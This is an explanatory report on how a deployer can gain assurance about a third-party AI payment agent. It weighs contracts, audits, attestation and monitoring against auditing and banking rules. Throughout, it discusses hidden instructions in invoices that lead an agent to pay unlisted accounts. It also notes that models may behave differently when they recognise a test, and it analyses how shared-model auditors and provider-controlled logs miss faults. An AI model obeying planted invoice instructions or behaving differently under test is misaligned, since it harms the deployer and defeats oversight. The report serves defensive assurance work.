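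A deployer can sometimes learn more from the price of a larger promise than from the standard promise. The wholesaler could ask what it would cost to raise the cap from €240,000 to €2 million. At the assumed 27% chance of getting through all three steps, the provider would expect to pay an extra €475,200 if the claim were false. If the provider asks €20,000 for the higher cap, it presumably puts the chance that the claim is false at 4% or less. This inference holds only if the provider has thought about the risk and could survive paying. A refusal at any price is harder to interpret, because it may reflect a cautious lawyer or company policy rather than doubts about the agent.

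### Public pledges

AI companies also make promises to the public, and deployers sometimes cite these promises as a reason for trust. People outside the company usually cannot claim compensation if it breaks one, so *R* is close to zero, and the company can withdraw the promise without anyone else's agreement.

Anthropic had pledged in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development of a model if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that pledge in a new version that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor and Transformer reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic reasoned that if a careful developer stops alone, less careful ones carry on and set the pace. That may well be right, but it does not help a customer that had relied on the pledge. If Anthropic had made the same promise in a fixed-term contract,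 it would have needed the customer's agreement to drop it, or would have had to pay for the breach.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 has more signatories but no more legal force. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump, and it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. A deployer therefore has no claim against a signatory that never appoints an auditor. If the signatory does appoint one, the deployer can at least ask to see the auditor's report, which would be more useful than the signature.

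When a company drops a pledge, journalists, employees and politicians notice, as they did with Anthropic, and the company's reputation suffers. A public contract has the same effect. But a contract differs less from a pledge than it appears to when it consists of the provider's standard terms. In every set of terms that *Terms of (Ab)Use* examined, the provider could change the terms at any time and the customer had 30 days to accept or leave, so a warranty in those terms lasts about a month. The wholesaler should ask for a signed agreement that neither side can change alone before the year ends.

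### Insurance for AI losses

Deployers can now be less certain that ordinary insurance policies will cover what the provider does not. The insurance data company Verisk wrote optional exclusions for generative AI that US insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI risks. Insurers may not use that permission if they get it, and exclusions vary a good deal between insurers.

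General liability policies mostly cover injury and property damage, so they would rarely have covered a misdirected payment anyway. The wholesaler should look at its crime or cyber policy. Some of these policies cover money that a fraudster tricks an employee into sending, but an insurer could argue that an agent is not an employee. The wholesaler should get the insurer's answer in writing before the agent makes its first payment.

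In 2025, Armilla, a company that assesses AI systems, launched a specialist insurance policy with underwriters at Lloyd's of London. The policy pays for some losses when a system performs worse than it did when Armilla assessed it. This kind of cover needs a measured baseline and protects only against decline from it, so it would not cover losses from an agent that obeyed one hostile invoice in 50 at the assessment and still does.

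An insurer's decision to cover an agent can be better evidence than the provider's promise, because the insurer risks its own money and has no agent to sell. But the insurer must have examined that particular agent and stand to lose a meaningful amount. An insurer that adds AI cover to a thousand policies with a limit of €50,000 each may not have looked at any of the agents.

The provider's insurance affects how much the wholesaler could collect. The wholesaler can ask for the insurer's certificate and check that the policy covers the agent's payments. It should also ask about the policy's total limit for the year. If the start-up with 100 customers had €5 million of cover on top of its €3 million in assets, and a failure hit every customer, they would still recover only a third of what the start-up owed them.

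### The wholesaler's contract

In the hypothetical case, the provider's standard terms cap liability at one year's fees and include no warranty about payments. The wholesaler asks for a signed agreement that overrides those terms and gets some of what it wants.

| Clause | What the provider accepts | What it does for the wholesaler |
|---|---|---|
| Warranty | To repay any payment to an account off the supplier list, up to €240,000 a year | Moves a small part of the loss |
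| Indemnity | Intellectual property claims only | Nothing for this claim |
| Changes | 30 days' notice before a new model; notice within seven days after a change to the prompt, tools or PDF reader; a signed statement of the version every month | Adds evidence about the version in use, if the provider keeps the promise |
| Incidents | Notice within 72 hours of suspecting that the agent has obeyed a hostile invoice at any customer | Warns of attacks that the wholesaler has not yet met |
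| Logs | The harness's log every evening | Adds a record to compare with the bank statement |
| Audit | Refused, along with the provider's own test results | Leaves that evidence missing |
| Suspension and exit | The wholesaler may stop the agent at any time, and may leave without penalty after one payment off the list | Limits the loss |

The provider agrees to the warranty readily, which is consistent with the calculation that €64,800 is cheap for careful and careless providers alike. It resists the notice clauses for longer because its engineers change the prompt most weeks and would have to keep track of the changes. Those clauses are probably worth more to the wholesaler than the repayment. After each notice, the wholesaler can lower the agent's payment limit or move urgent suppliers to the manual process until someone has repeated the security firm's test.

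The wholesaler can now enter the provider's monthly statement, signed by a named officer, on the worksheet beside "whether the version in use is the one tested", and it marks the entry as a declaration. The provider's own test results are still missing.

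## How auditing, banking and AI rules rank the four

The wholesaler's worksheet now draws on a bank statement, a security firm's test, the harness's log and a monthly statement signed by an officer of the provider. These deserve different amounts of trust. Financial auditors and bank supervisors have ranked such evidence for decades, because they also judge companies they can only partly observe. Lawmakers have started to rank evidence about AI, with different results.

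### Auditors put outside evidence first

Auditors of company accounts follow International Standard on Auditing (ISA) 500 on what counts as evidence. The UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, publishes a national edition, *ISA (UK) 500 (Updated January 2020)*. It treats evidence as generally more reliable when it comes "from independent sources outside the entity". Evidence that auditors obtain themselves outranks evidence they get indirectly, so watching a clerk apply a control is stronger evidence than asking whether the clerk applies it. Documents outrank spoken statements, and originals outrank copies. A company's own records are more reliable if it has effective controls over how staff prepare and keep them.

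This order makes sense even if the provider is honest. A provider that misunderstands its own agent will repeat the mistake in its letter, its dashboard and its answers to questions, whereas the bank records where the money went. For past payments, the wholesaler should therefore rank the bank statement first, followed by the harness's log, the officer's signed statement and, last, a salesperson's assurance over the phone.

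The FRC qualifies this order by warning that an independent source may be unreliable if it doesn't know the subject. For example, a fully independent accountant who has never tested a language model could certify that an agent resists hidden instructions, but the certificate would be very weak evidence.

Evidence also has to address the right question. An auditor who suspects that a company has left out some of its debts has to look at later payments, unpaid invoices and suppliers' statements, because checking the recorded debts will not reveal the missing ones. For the same reason, the wholesaler has to start from the bank statement when it looks for payments missing from the harness's log. Collecting more evidence also does not make up for poor quality. If an officer copies the version number from the same internal dashboard each month, twelve monthly statements are hardly better than one.

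If two sources disagree, the auditor must decide what further work would resolve the conflict and whether it affects other parts of the audit. Suppose the officer's statement for March gives version 4.2, but the harness's log shows version 4.3 from 12 March. Under the auditors' rule, the wholesaler would ask the provider to explain the difference instead of assuming the log is wrong, and would reconsider the officer's earlier statements.

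### Why auditors ask for a letter they don't fully trust

Near the end of an audit, managers sign a letter confirming, among other things, that they have given the auditor all the relevant information. Ireland's audit regulator, IAASA, says in its standard on these written representations, *ISA (Ireland) 580* (2018), that they "do not provide sufficient appropriate audit evidence on their own". Under the FRC's edition of ISA 500, answers to an auditor's questions are useful but ordinarily not enough to show that a control worked.

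The letter is still compulsory, because other evidence can't show whether managers have met certain responsibilities. For example, no search of the files can prove that nobody held one back. Under the edition reproduced in Chartered Accountants Ireland's *Auditing and Assurance Standards and Guidance*, the auditor must decline to give an opinion on the accounts if managers refuse to sign or if the auditor finds their letter unreliable on these points.

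An auditor can therefore learn more from a missing declaration than from a signed one. The wholesaler can cautiously apply this to its provider's refusal to share its own test results. A company under audit has a duty to cooperate, but the provider had none, so its refusal might reflect a general policy. A refusal to sign the monthly version statement would be harder to excuse, since the provider has already agreed to supply it.

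Auditors face a similar problem with promises, because there may be little evidence of what managers intend. The FRC suggests looking at whether managers have carried out their stated intentions before, why they chose this course, and whether they can follow it. To check a notice clause, the wholesaler could ask another customer for last year's notices and compare their dates with when the agent's behaviour changed.

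The auditing standard also covers two difficulties that arise in testing agents. An auditor may use evidence from an earlier audit only after determining whether anything has changed that affects its relevance, much as the wholesaler treats the security firm's result as expired after a change. Observation is also limited evidence of what happens on other days, because people may perform a task differently when they are watched, and a model may do the same when it recognises a test.

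ISA 500 is under revision, but the planned changes are unlikely to reverse this order. IAASB's *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026) would redefine audit evidence and tighten the requirements for judging whether information is relevant and reliable. The board chose to keep general principles rather than write rules for particular technologies. Comments are due by 15 December 2026, and IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) targets the last quarter of 2027 for the final standards.

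### Grading a record by who could have changed it

ISA 500 lets a company's internal records earn trust through good controls. That is difficult to apply to an opaque agent, since the deployer usually can't examine the controls either. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, instead grade each record from 0 to 3 by the strongest adversary that it would withstand:

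- **0:** the agent's own account of what it did, which withstands nobody.
- **1:** a log the provider controls, which the agent cannot alter but the provider can.
- **2:** a record whose hash an outside witness holds, so that nobody can change it unnoticed afterwards.
- **3:** a record made inside attested hardware, which also guards against someone inventing it in the first place.

The harness's log gets at most a 1, and less if the agent can write to it. Another scale grades the examiner. People reviewing their own work get the lowest grade, followed by a second team under the same managers, then an outside firm paid by the audited company. The highest grade goes to an examiner who is appointed and paid by somebody else and has enforceable rights of access. It is good that the wholesaler paid for its security firm, but the provider could have withdrawn the firm's access at any time. An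 audit's overall grade is the lowest it receives on any scale, including one for the AI components that the examiner and the agent share, so an audit by an excellent examiner who reads only the provider's logs would get a low grade.

This is a proposal with a mathematical model behind it, and nobody has shown that buyers who use the grades make better decisions. Ghanem and Al-Bander also point out that a high grade doesn't mean a record is complete. They cite a company that observed 3,413 public web addresses and had to exclude 82 because its tool might have read only part of the page. For 74 of these, the reading stopped exactly at the tool's size limit of about 8 megabytes. A hash of such a reading would be genuine, but it would be evidence of only the beginning of the page. The wholesaler's signed export could similarly stop at 10,000 rows in a month with 20,000 payments. Every record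 should therefore come with a note of what it was meant to cover, whether the reading finished, and what was left out.

### European banks must keep the right to look

Banks have long rented important computer systems from other companies. In the EU, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has governed these arrangements since 17 January 2025. It also covers insurers and most other financial firms, and it would normally apply to an AI agent rented over the internet.

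If a service supports a critical or important function, the contract must give the bank, any examiner it appoints and its supervisor "unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit". The supplier must report developments that might materially affect the service, and the bank must have a tested plan for leaving the supplier. If an inspection would affect the rights of the supplier's other customers, the bank and supplier can agree on another form of assurance.

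The wholesaler's provider refused any audit, so it could not sell its agent to an EU bank for a critical function on the terms the wholesaler accepted. Other deployers can use this in negotiations by asking what terms their provider offers banks. A provider that already gives banks an audit clause can't easily claim that audits are impossible.

However, a small bank cannot inspect a large cloud company by itself. So the 2019 outsourcing guidelines from the European Banking Authority (EBA), which writes common rules for EU bank supervisors, let banks share an audit with the supplier's other customers (a *pooled audit*). Banks may also use the supplier's certificates and audit reports, but for critical or important functions they "should not rely solely on these reports over time". Technical standards under DORA contain a similar limit.

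The words "over time" allow a bank to rely on a certificate at first. Even then, the bank must check that the report covers the systems and controls that matter to it, is up to date, and includes tests of whether the controls worked. It must be satisfied that the examiner is competent and that later versions will keep covering the same systems. It also needs a contractual right to ask for a wider scope and must keep the right to do its own audit.

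The right to audit gives the certificate much of its value. A supplier that knows a customer may audit it has a reason to keep its certificate accurate, and the customer can investigate if the report raises a question. The wholesaler holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and a SOC 2 report but has no right to check the evidence behind either. By the EBA's reasoning, these documents should count for less than they would for a bank with audit rights.

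In European banking, DORA's contract rules mainly cover clauses that produce evidence or let the bank leave the supplier, whereas most buyers negotiate hardest over compensation, which shifts the loss to the supplier. Under DORA, the bank remains fully responsible for its own legal duties however much the supplier promises to pay.

### American supervisors turn to outcomes

In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance known as SR 11-7 on quantitative models, such as formulas that predict loan defaults. Because vendors might withhold their code, the agencies told banks to compensate by testing how a model's output changed with different inputs, comparing it with other models, and checking its predictions against the bank's own results. Banks also needed contingency plans in case a vendor stopped supporting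 its model.

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026, and the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) issued the same text. The new version still acknowledges that banks may not receive a vendor's code, data or methods, but says "the principles of model risk management remain applicable." Sound practice is to understand the vendor's design and development data as far as possible, monitor the model, and compare its output with actual outcomes. For example, if a vendor's model predicts that 2% of a group of loans will default, the bank can check the prediction by counting the defaults, without seeing any code.

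The section on vendors no longer calls for contingency plans, and the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell describes the new expectations for checking vendors' models as streamlined. But the guidance contains something close to a compensating control. If a bank has an urgent business need to use a model before validation is finished, it should pay closer attention to the model's limitations, tell the people affected about them, and consider restricting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. The wholesaler could treat each new version of its agent this way, with a lower payment limit until the security firm has repeated its test.

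None of this applies directly to agents. In a footnote, the three agencies exclude generative and agentic AI because it is new and changing quickly, though they still expect banks to use their own risk management to decide what controls such tools need. The guidance is also unenforceable. Supervisors will not criticise a bank for departing from it, but they may act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

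The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November 2026 with a framework for its bank examiners. The framework refers to generative and agentic AI as "super intelligence". According to the National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* (2026), it focuses on what an agent may do, which systems it can reach, and which of its decisions need a person's approval. Examiners may also consider whether the bank tests its controls, keeps enough records to reconstruct significant actions, and can suspend the agent or reverse the harm. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) emphasises that the framework creates no new expectations and mostly describes what a bank "may" or "could" do, so it would be wrong to quote it as a list of requirements.

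The questions supervisors ask are perhaps more informative. Sources told Reuters that the three agencies were asking banks how they limit agents, who monitors and approves the agents' actions, whether the bank can trace and audit their decisions, and how it would shut them down (Khaleej Times, *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say*, 2026). These questions concern what the bank itself can see and stop, so it could not answer any of them with a certificate from the provider.

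Contracts come up mainly in lawyers' advice. PYMNTS's *OCC Brings Agentic AI Into Bank Examinations* reports that Alexander Boyd of the law firm Polsinelli recommends clauses on changes, incidents, audit rights and liability for unauthorised actions. He also warns that an existing vendor may add an agent to its product under a contract signed before the agent existed. The official position may still develop. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* reports that the FDIC has asked for comments on its technology examinations in a document that names agentic AI.

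### The EU's AI Act relies more on the provider's word

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events". Amendments in 2026 postponed this duty. Zhao gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products covered by Annex I. Providers and deployers must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months.

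The AI Act doesn't require an independent party to write the log, so a harness that records its own actions can satisfy Article 12. As Zhao observes, Article 12 also doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim. A deployer who is told "our logging complies with the AI Act" can therefore conclude only that a log exists.

The Act also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and a company that supplies a component, which can include the underlying model. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and help that the provider needs to meet its legal duties. Free, open-source components are exempt unless they are general-purpose models. The requirement could help a provider get test results from the company whose model it rents. It gives the deployer no equivalent right against the provider, so the deployer would benefit only if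 the provider passed the results on.

For most of the listed uses, the provider may assess its own system and sign a declaration that it complies, without an outside examiner. An auditor would call this a written representation. The declaration has some support, because the provider must prepare technical documents that the authorities can demand, and it risks a fine if the declaration is false. The fine raises *R*, what the provider expects to pay for a false claim, but only as far as the authorities are likely to find out. Brundage and colleagues are sceptical of companies that check their own work because of the results in other industries.

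Outside examiners have a larger role in the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025. If a model could cause very large-scale harm, signatories agree to have it tested by qualified independent evaluators as well as by their own staff. They may skip the independent testing if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they search properly and find no qualified evaluator. The second exception is understandable while evaluators are scarce, but a company that wanted to avoid scrutiny might not search very hard. The evaluators test the model, not the agents that other companies build on it.

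Guidance can be even vaguer. According to Ghanem and Al-Bander, the UK's 2026 risk-management toolkit for public-sector AI calls for testing by people "independent from the AI project team". It doesn't specify how independent they must be, so colleagues outside the team might qualify. The toolkit also recommends logging that makes a system auditable, but doesn't explain how much a log can prove.

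The wholesaler benefits little from any of this, because paying invoices is not on the AI Act's high-risk list. If the wholesaler wants logs, access or an outside test, it must get them by contract.

### Where the comparison with other suppliers breaks down

The auditing and banking rules were developed for suppliers whose conduct depends on staff, procedures and ordinary code. Unlike a payroll company of that kind, an AI agent might pay a stranger because a timesheet contains an instruction to do so, since the agent receives data and instructions in the same text.

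People also act on what they read, and fraudsters have fooled many accounts clerks with forged emails from the boss. This is one reason banks require two people to approve large transfers. Clerks differ from one another, so the second may notice what the first missed. But copies of an agent share one model and its weaknesses, so a second copy would be a poor check on the first.

This weakens the inferences that the older rules allow. An accountant who tests 25 approvals can draw conclusions about the rest because the same procedure produced them all. An agent's clean record supports weaker conclusions about its future behaviour, because a fraudster may write some of the invoices it processes next month. Comparing a model's output with real outcomes has a similar limit. In its guidance, the Federal Reserve asks banks to watch for changes in products, clients and markets. Such changes usually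 show up in the results as they develop, but a new hostile instruction may not show up until the agent has made the first payment.

A bank may reasonably check a supplier's certificate once a year, but Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit of an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. Auditors usually check whether the supplier has changed since the last audit. That is not enough for an AI agent, because an unchanged agent can still obey malicious instructions in a new invoice.

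Auditors' ranking of evidence about the past still holds, because it depends on who wrote the record, not on how the agent reads. Supervisors' interest in limits and shutdown also still applies, because these controls work whatever the agent has read, as long as they sit outside it. Polsinelli advises banks to test whether their controls still work when someone hides instructions in the content an agent reads. A deployer that borrows the older rules should add that test, because those rules were written for suppliers that didn't need it.

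The table compares the regimes on the evidence or terms that each accepts. The US row describes recommended practice, since neither document is binding.

| Regime | Accepts alone | Accepts only in combination | Never accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditing (ISA 500 and 580) | Sometimes, evidence that the auditor obtains directly or from a knowledgeable outsider, if it settles the point | The company's own records, after checks on their accuracy and completeness; answers to questions; signed representations | A signed representation as sufficient proof of what it states |
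| EU banking (DORA and the EBA guidelines), for critical functions | An audit by the bank, its appointed examiner or a group of customers, if it covers the right systems | Certificates and the supplier's own audit reports, with a continuing right to audit | A contract with no right to audit or agreed alternative; certificates as the only evidence over time |
| US banking (2026 model guidance and OCC framework) | No single control | For ordinary vendor models, an understanding of the design with monitoring and outcome tests; for agents, limits, oversight, records and a way to stop them | A vendor's secrecy as a reason to skip risk management |
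| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | For most listed uses, the provider's own assessment as the route to market, subject to later checks | Automatic logs, alongside technical documents and human oversight | A system that cannot record events automatically |
| EU code of practice, for the riskiest general-purpose models | The company's own tests, if one of the two exceptions applies | The company's own tests with an independent evaluation | The company's own tests when neither exception applies |

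## Weighing the four controls against one another

Auditors and supervisors rank evidence by type, but a deployer has to weigh it for a particular claim. The table compares the four controls for each of the five kinds of claim, assuming each control works as well as it can.

| Claim | Attestation | External audit access | Behavioural monitoring | Contractual commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity: "the agent in service is the one we tested" | Settles, if sound hardware measures the model, prompt, harness and tools; a signed letter only supports | Supports: an examiner can check the version on the day of the visit | Supports: changed behaviour can reveal a new version, but unchanged behaviour cannot rule one out | Supports: the provider must announce changes, though it may fail to |
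| Past conduct: "every payment in March went to a listed account" | Supports: an accountant can sign an opinion on the month's payments | Supports: an examiner can read the provider's logs, which may omit payments | Settles, if the independent record is complete and the rule is exact | Says nothing: a promise to keep a rule does not show that the agent kept it |
| Future conduct: "the agent will not pay an unlisted account" | Says nothing: a hash does not show how the software treats an unfamiliar invoice | Supports: the examiner tries a sample of hostile invoices | Supports, as far as future invoices resemble past ones | Supports, if a careless provider would lose too much by signing |
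| Provider's practices: "we delete invoices after 30 days" | Supports: an accountant can test a sample of the provider's controls | Supports: an examiner can read internal records and question staff | Says nothing: the deployer sees payments, not the provider's storage | Says nothing: the customer would rarely discover a breach |
| Loss: "we will refund any wrong payment" | Says nothing: neither a hash nor a certificate creates a debt | Says nothing: an examiner of the agent does not check who must pay | Says nothing: a record shows the loss, not who owes it | Settles who owes the money, up to the cap, but not whether the provider can pay |

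None of the four settles a claim about future conduct, which is the one the wholesaler cares about most.

### What each control needs from the others

The controls depend on one another, so a deployer who reads along one row and buys only the strongest control for its claim can waste money.

An audit needs attestation, which can show that the tested version is still in service and so keep the result usable.

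A contract needs monitoring, because the wholesaler can claim repayment only for a wrong payment that it has noticed and can prove.

An audit also needs a contract that guarantees access. The wholesaler's security firm tested a spare copy of the agent because the provider allowed it, but the signed agreement contains no right to a second test. If the provider replaces the model in March and refuses another test, the wholesaler's result will be out of date and it will have no way to get a new one. A deployer should therefore negotiate the right to repeat a test before it pays for the first one.

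### How far a result should change the wholesaler's mind

A result is strong evidence for a claim if it is much more likely when the claim is true than when the claim is false. The *likelihood ratio* is the first probability divided by the second, so a ratio of 1 means the result is not evidence either way. The ratio measures a control's *assurance value*, which is how much the control's result should change a reasonable person's belief in the claim.

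To use the ratio, the wholesaler multiplies it by the odds it gave the claim beforehand:

odds after the result = odds before × likelihood ratio

The probabilities below are assumptions for illustration. The wholesaler initially estimates a 20% chance that the agent has a fault, meaning that some hidden instruction would make it pay an account that is not on the supplier list. The odds that the agent has no such fault are therefore 4 to 1.

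If the agent has no fault, the security firm's audit has a 0.95 chance of coming back clean. The remaining 0.05 allows for mistakes in the test, such as an outdated supplier list in the simulated bank. If the agent has a fault, the audit still has a 0.5 chance of coming back clean, because the firm may not think of the invoice that would reveal it. A clean audit therefore multiplies the odds that the agent has no fault by 0.95 / 0.5 = 1.9, which raises them to 7.6 to 1 and lowers the chance of a fault to about 11.6%.

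The wholesaler then runs its evening checks for some months and finds nothing. That outcome has probability 0.98 without a fault, since a late update to the supplier list can cause a false alarm. With a fault, it has probability 0.6, mainly because no fraudster may have found the wording that works. If the audit and the monitoring miss faults independently, the chance that one remains is

(0.2 × 0.5 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.98) = 0.06 / 0.8048 ≈ 7.5%

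Bad results would have changed the wholesaler's estimate much more. A failed audit is ten times as likely with a fault as without one, so it would have raised the estimated chance of a fault from 20% to about 71%.

Attestation that the tested version was in service would not change the chance of a fault estimated from the other results, because a faulty agent matches its own hash as reliably as a sound one, giving a likelihood ratio of 1. The match still matters because the audit's result applies only to the tested version. At the 10% weekly chance of an important change assumed earlier, that version has only about a 25% chance of still being in service after 13 weeks. If any changed version brings back the original 20% chance of a fault, the wholesaler's figure after the clean audit would rise from 11.6% to about 17.9% over those weeks without attestation.

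| What the wholesaler has | Chance of a fault | Expected loss in a year |
|---|---|---|
| No evidence yet | 20% | €400,000 |
| A clean audit of the version in service | 11.6% | €233,000 |
| The same audit after 13 weeks, with no attestation | 17.9% | €358,000 |
| A clean audit and clean monitoring that miss faults independently | 7.5% | €149,000 |
| A clean audit and clean monitoring that miss the same faults | 11.6% | €233,000 |

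The last column shows the chance of a fault multiplied by the €2 million the wholesaler expects to lose if one occurs. The provider's capped promise to repay hardly changes this figure. With an 11.6% chance of a fault and a recovery of €64,800, the promise is worth about €7,500 a year.

### When two checks miss the same fault

The 7.5% figure assumes that the monitoring is as likely to catch a fault the audit missed as any other fault, which is doubtful. A fault that the security firm missed probably responds only to wording that experienced attackers did not think of. Fraudsters may also take a long time to find that wording, and until they do, the evening check has nothing to detect.

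A *common-cause miss* is a fault that two checks both overlook for the same reason. In the extreme case, monitoring misses every fault that the audit missed, and the chance of a fault stays at about 11.6%. (It actually rises to 11.8%, because a sound agent can trigger a false alarm, while an agent with one of these faults never triggers an alarm.) The wholesaler should assume a chance closer to 11.6% than to 7.5%, even though its two checks use completely different methods.

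*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) gives the general rule that a second piece of evidence adds most when it would be surprising given the first piece alone, but unsurprising if the claim is also true. After a clean audit, the wholesaler would already expect clean monitoring about 94% of the time, assuming the two controls miss problems independently. A clean monitoring result therefore raises confidence in the claim only from 88.4% to 92.5%.

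The problem is worse when both checks use similar AI models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The study used 1,000 sentence pairs and took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer for each. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such pair.

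Kohli converts this overlap into an equivalent number of independent votes. With *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *r*, that number is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

At the measured correlation of 0.391, nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more similar judges could not raise that above about 2.6. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Differences in difficulty explained little of the shortfall, although some sentences are ambiguous. The experiment tested language judgements, so the exact figures may not apply to audits of agents.

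A check from another vendor is not automatically better. In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) had a coding agent write three small services and tests for them, then planted 46 faults in the services. The agent's own tests caught 85.1% of the faults on average. Tests written by a second copy of the same model, which had not seen the first copy's work when it began, caught 95.4%. Tests written by a model from another provider caught 85.1%, the same as the agent's own.

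The study compared only one pair of models, so the second provider's model may have been worse at the task. The coding agent made no mistakes of its own, so the study could not show whether two copies of a model share a misunderstanding. It does show that an independent examiner must also be competent, and that an examiner that starts fresh can help even when it uses the same model.

### A payee list enforced outside the agent

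A barrier outside the agent avoids much of this difficulty. If the bank refused every payment to an account that wasn't on the supplier list, the wording of an invoice couldn't change its decision, because the bank would never read the invoice. A forbidden payment would require both a fault in the agent and a gap in the barrier, such as a second payment route that nobody had blocked.

Assume a 1% chance of such a gap. The agent still has a 20% chance of a fault, but the chance that it has a fault that can lead to a forbidden payment is 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.2%. The expected loss falls from €400,000 to €4,000 without any audit, whereas the €40,000 audit reduced it to €233,000. Multiplying the two chances is easier to justify here because the failures have different causes. The agent fails when it misreads an invoice, and the barrier fails when somebody configures it badly.

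Zhao recommends the same step for the email agent. The mail gateway should check for a valid approval before it delivers a message, so that the firm doesn't find out only afterwards that the approval was missing.

The wholesaler's bank does not offer such a list, and the provider keeps the account's credentials. Moving the agent's account to a bank that does might be worth more than another year of audits. The move would not stop duplicate payments, inflated invoices or an employee who adds a fraudster's account to the list, so the wholesaler would still need its other checks.

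### Grading an audit on three scales

The grading system for audits that Ghanem and Al-Bander proposed in September 2026 accounts for common-cause misses. It has a third scale, also from 0 to 3, alongside those described earlier for evidence and for control of the auditor. This scale covers the technical components that the auditor's AI shares with the agent, including the model, its training for good behaviour, its tools, its filters and the machines it runs on.

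An auditor that uses the same model and setup as the agent gets 0 for shared components. One that uses a different model family from another vendor, with different tools, gets 2. To get 3, the auditor must share no trained component with the agent, or the important checks must run on ordinary code and be repeatable by anyone without the provider's help. If either side keeps its components secret, the grade can be at most 1. The wholesaler's provider keeps its components secret, so an audit in which the security firm used an AI model to write the hostile invoices could get at most 1.

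Ghanem and Al-Bander use the lowest grade as the overall grade because defeating one safeguard is enough to get an undeserved good report. A captured auditor will approve anything, an auditor built on the same model as the agent tends to miss what the agent misses, and altered records can support any account of what happened.

Their mathematical model adapts the *beta factor*, which reliability engineers use for machines with backup parts. Let *g* be the chance that a shared component makes both the agent and the auditor miss a fault, and let *q* be the chance that each misses it separately otherwise. Then

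chance that one misses = *g* + (1 − *g*)*q*

chance that both miss = *g* + (1 − *g*)*q*²

The beta factor is the share of one party's misses that come from *g*. Suppose the agent and the auditor each miss 10% of faults and the beta factor is 0.90. About 9% of all faults then escape both of them, so the auditor catches only 9.9% of the faults the agent missed. With a beta factor of 0.46, the auditor catches 50.9% of them, and with 0.05, it catches 85.9%.

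The model multiplies this catch rate by the chance that the auditor reports what it finds, which is 0.6 for an internal team, 0.9 for an outside firm paid by the audited company, and 1 for an auditor appointed by a third party. The result is zero if the agent reviews itself or if the fault leaves no record that the auditor could examine.

Ghanem and Al-Bander apply the model to an agent that matches invoices with orders and deliveries. The grades below are for control of the auditor, shared components and evidence, in that order. Each percentage is the chance of finding and reporting a fault that the agent missed.

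| Audit | Grades | Lowest | Hidden instruction suppresses a warning | Staff rewrite the log | Worst of four faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent reports on itself | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Internal team, same model family, provider's logs | 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 5.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Outside firm, same model family, tamper-evident records | 2, 0, 2 | 0 | 8.9% | 90.0% | 8.9% |
| Internal team, no shared components, attested records | 1, 3, 3 | 1 | 51.6% | 60.0% | 51.6% |
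| Regulator's auditor, no shared components, provider's logs | 3, 3, 1 | 1 | 85.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Suggested minimum for high-risk uses | 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 45.8% | 90.0% | 45.8% |
| Outside firm, no shared components, attested records | 2, 3, 3 | 2 | 77.3% | 90.0% | 77.3% |
| Regulator's auditor, otherwise the same | 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 85.9% | 100% | 85.9% |

In this model, an internal team with different technology does about six times as well in the worst case as an outside firm that uses the same model family as the agent. A buyer who assumes that independence means hiring an outsider would choose the worse of the two.

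Ghanem and Al-Bander calculated these percentages from a model rather than measuring them. They chose the reporting chances and most of the beta factors themselves, and derived the 0.46 from Kohli's panel of judges. The 5.9% for the internal team ranges from 2.0% to 15.7% under other plausible choices. The 77.3% for the outside firm falls to 45.8% if the auditor's ordinary code does nothing to reduce shared errors on the faults it cannot check. The zeros for audits that rely on the provider's logs follow from the assumption that such logs cannot reveal their own alteration, which is reasonable but not tested by the model. The model also does not penalise false alarms, so more auditing always looks better.

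Taiko Toeda, an outside commentator, found a further weakness, which the current version acknowledges. The model implies that every auditor who shares the agent's components would miss some of the same faults, however many auditors there are. At the correlation implied by Kohli's panel, nine such auditors would all miss a fault 4.64% of the time. Another model that fits the same data on pairs gives 0.94%. Data on pairs cannot distinguish the two models, so researchers would have to plant faults and test panels of three or more.

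### Where the scales are cut

Taking the lowest of three grades assumes that a 2 on one scale is as good as a 2 on another. But the grades only rank audits, and the designers chose where each level begins. If they split the level for outside firms paid by the audited company into two, based on how much of the firm's income came from that company, some audits would get a different overall grade even though nothing about them had changed.

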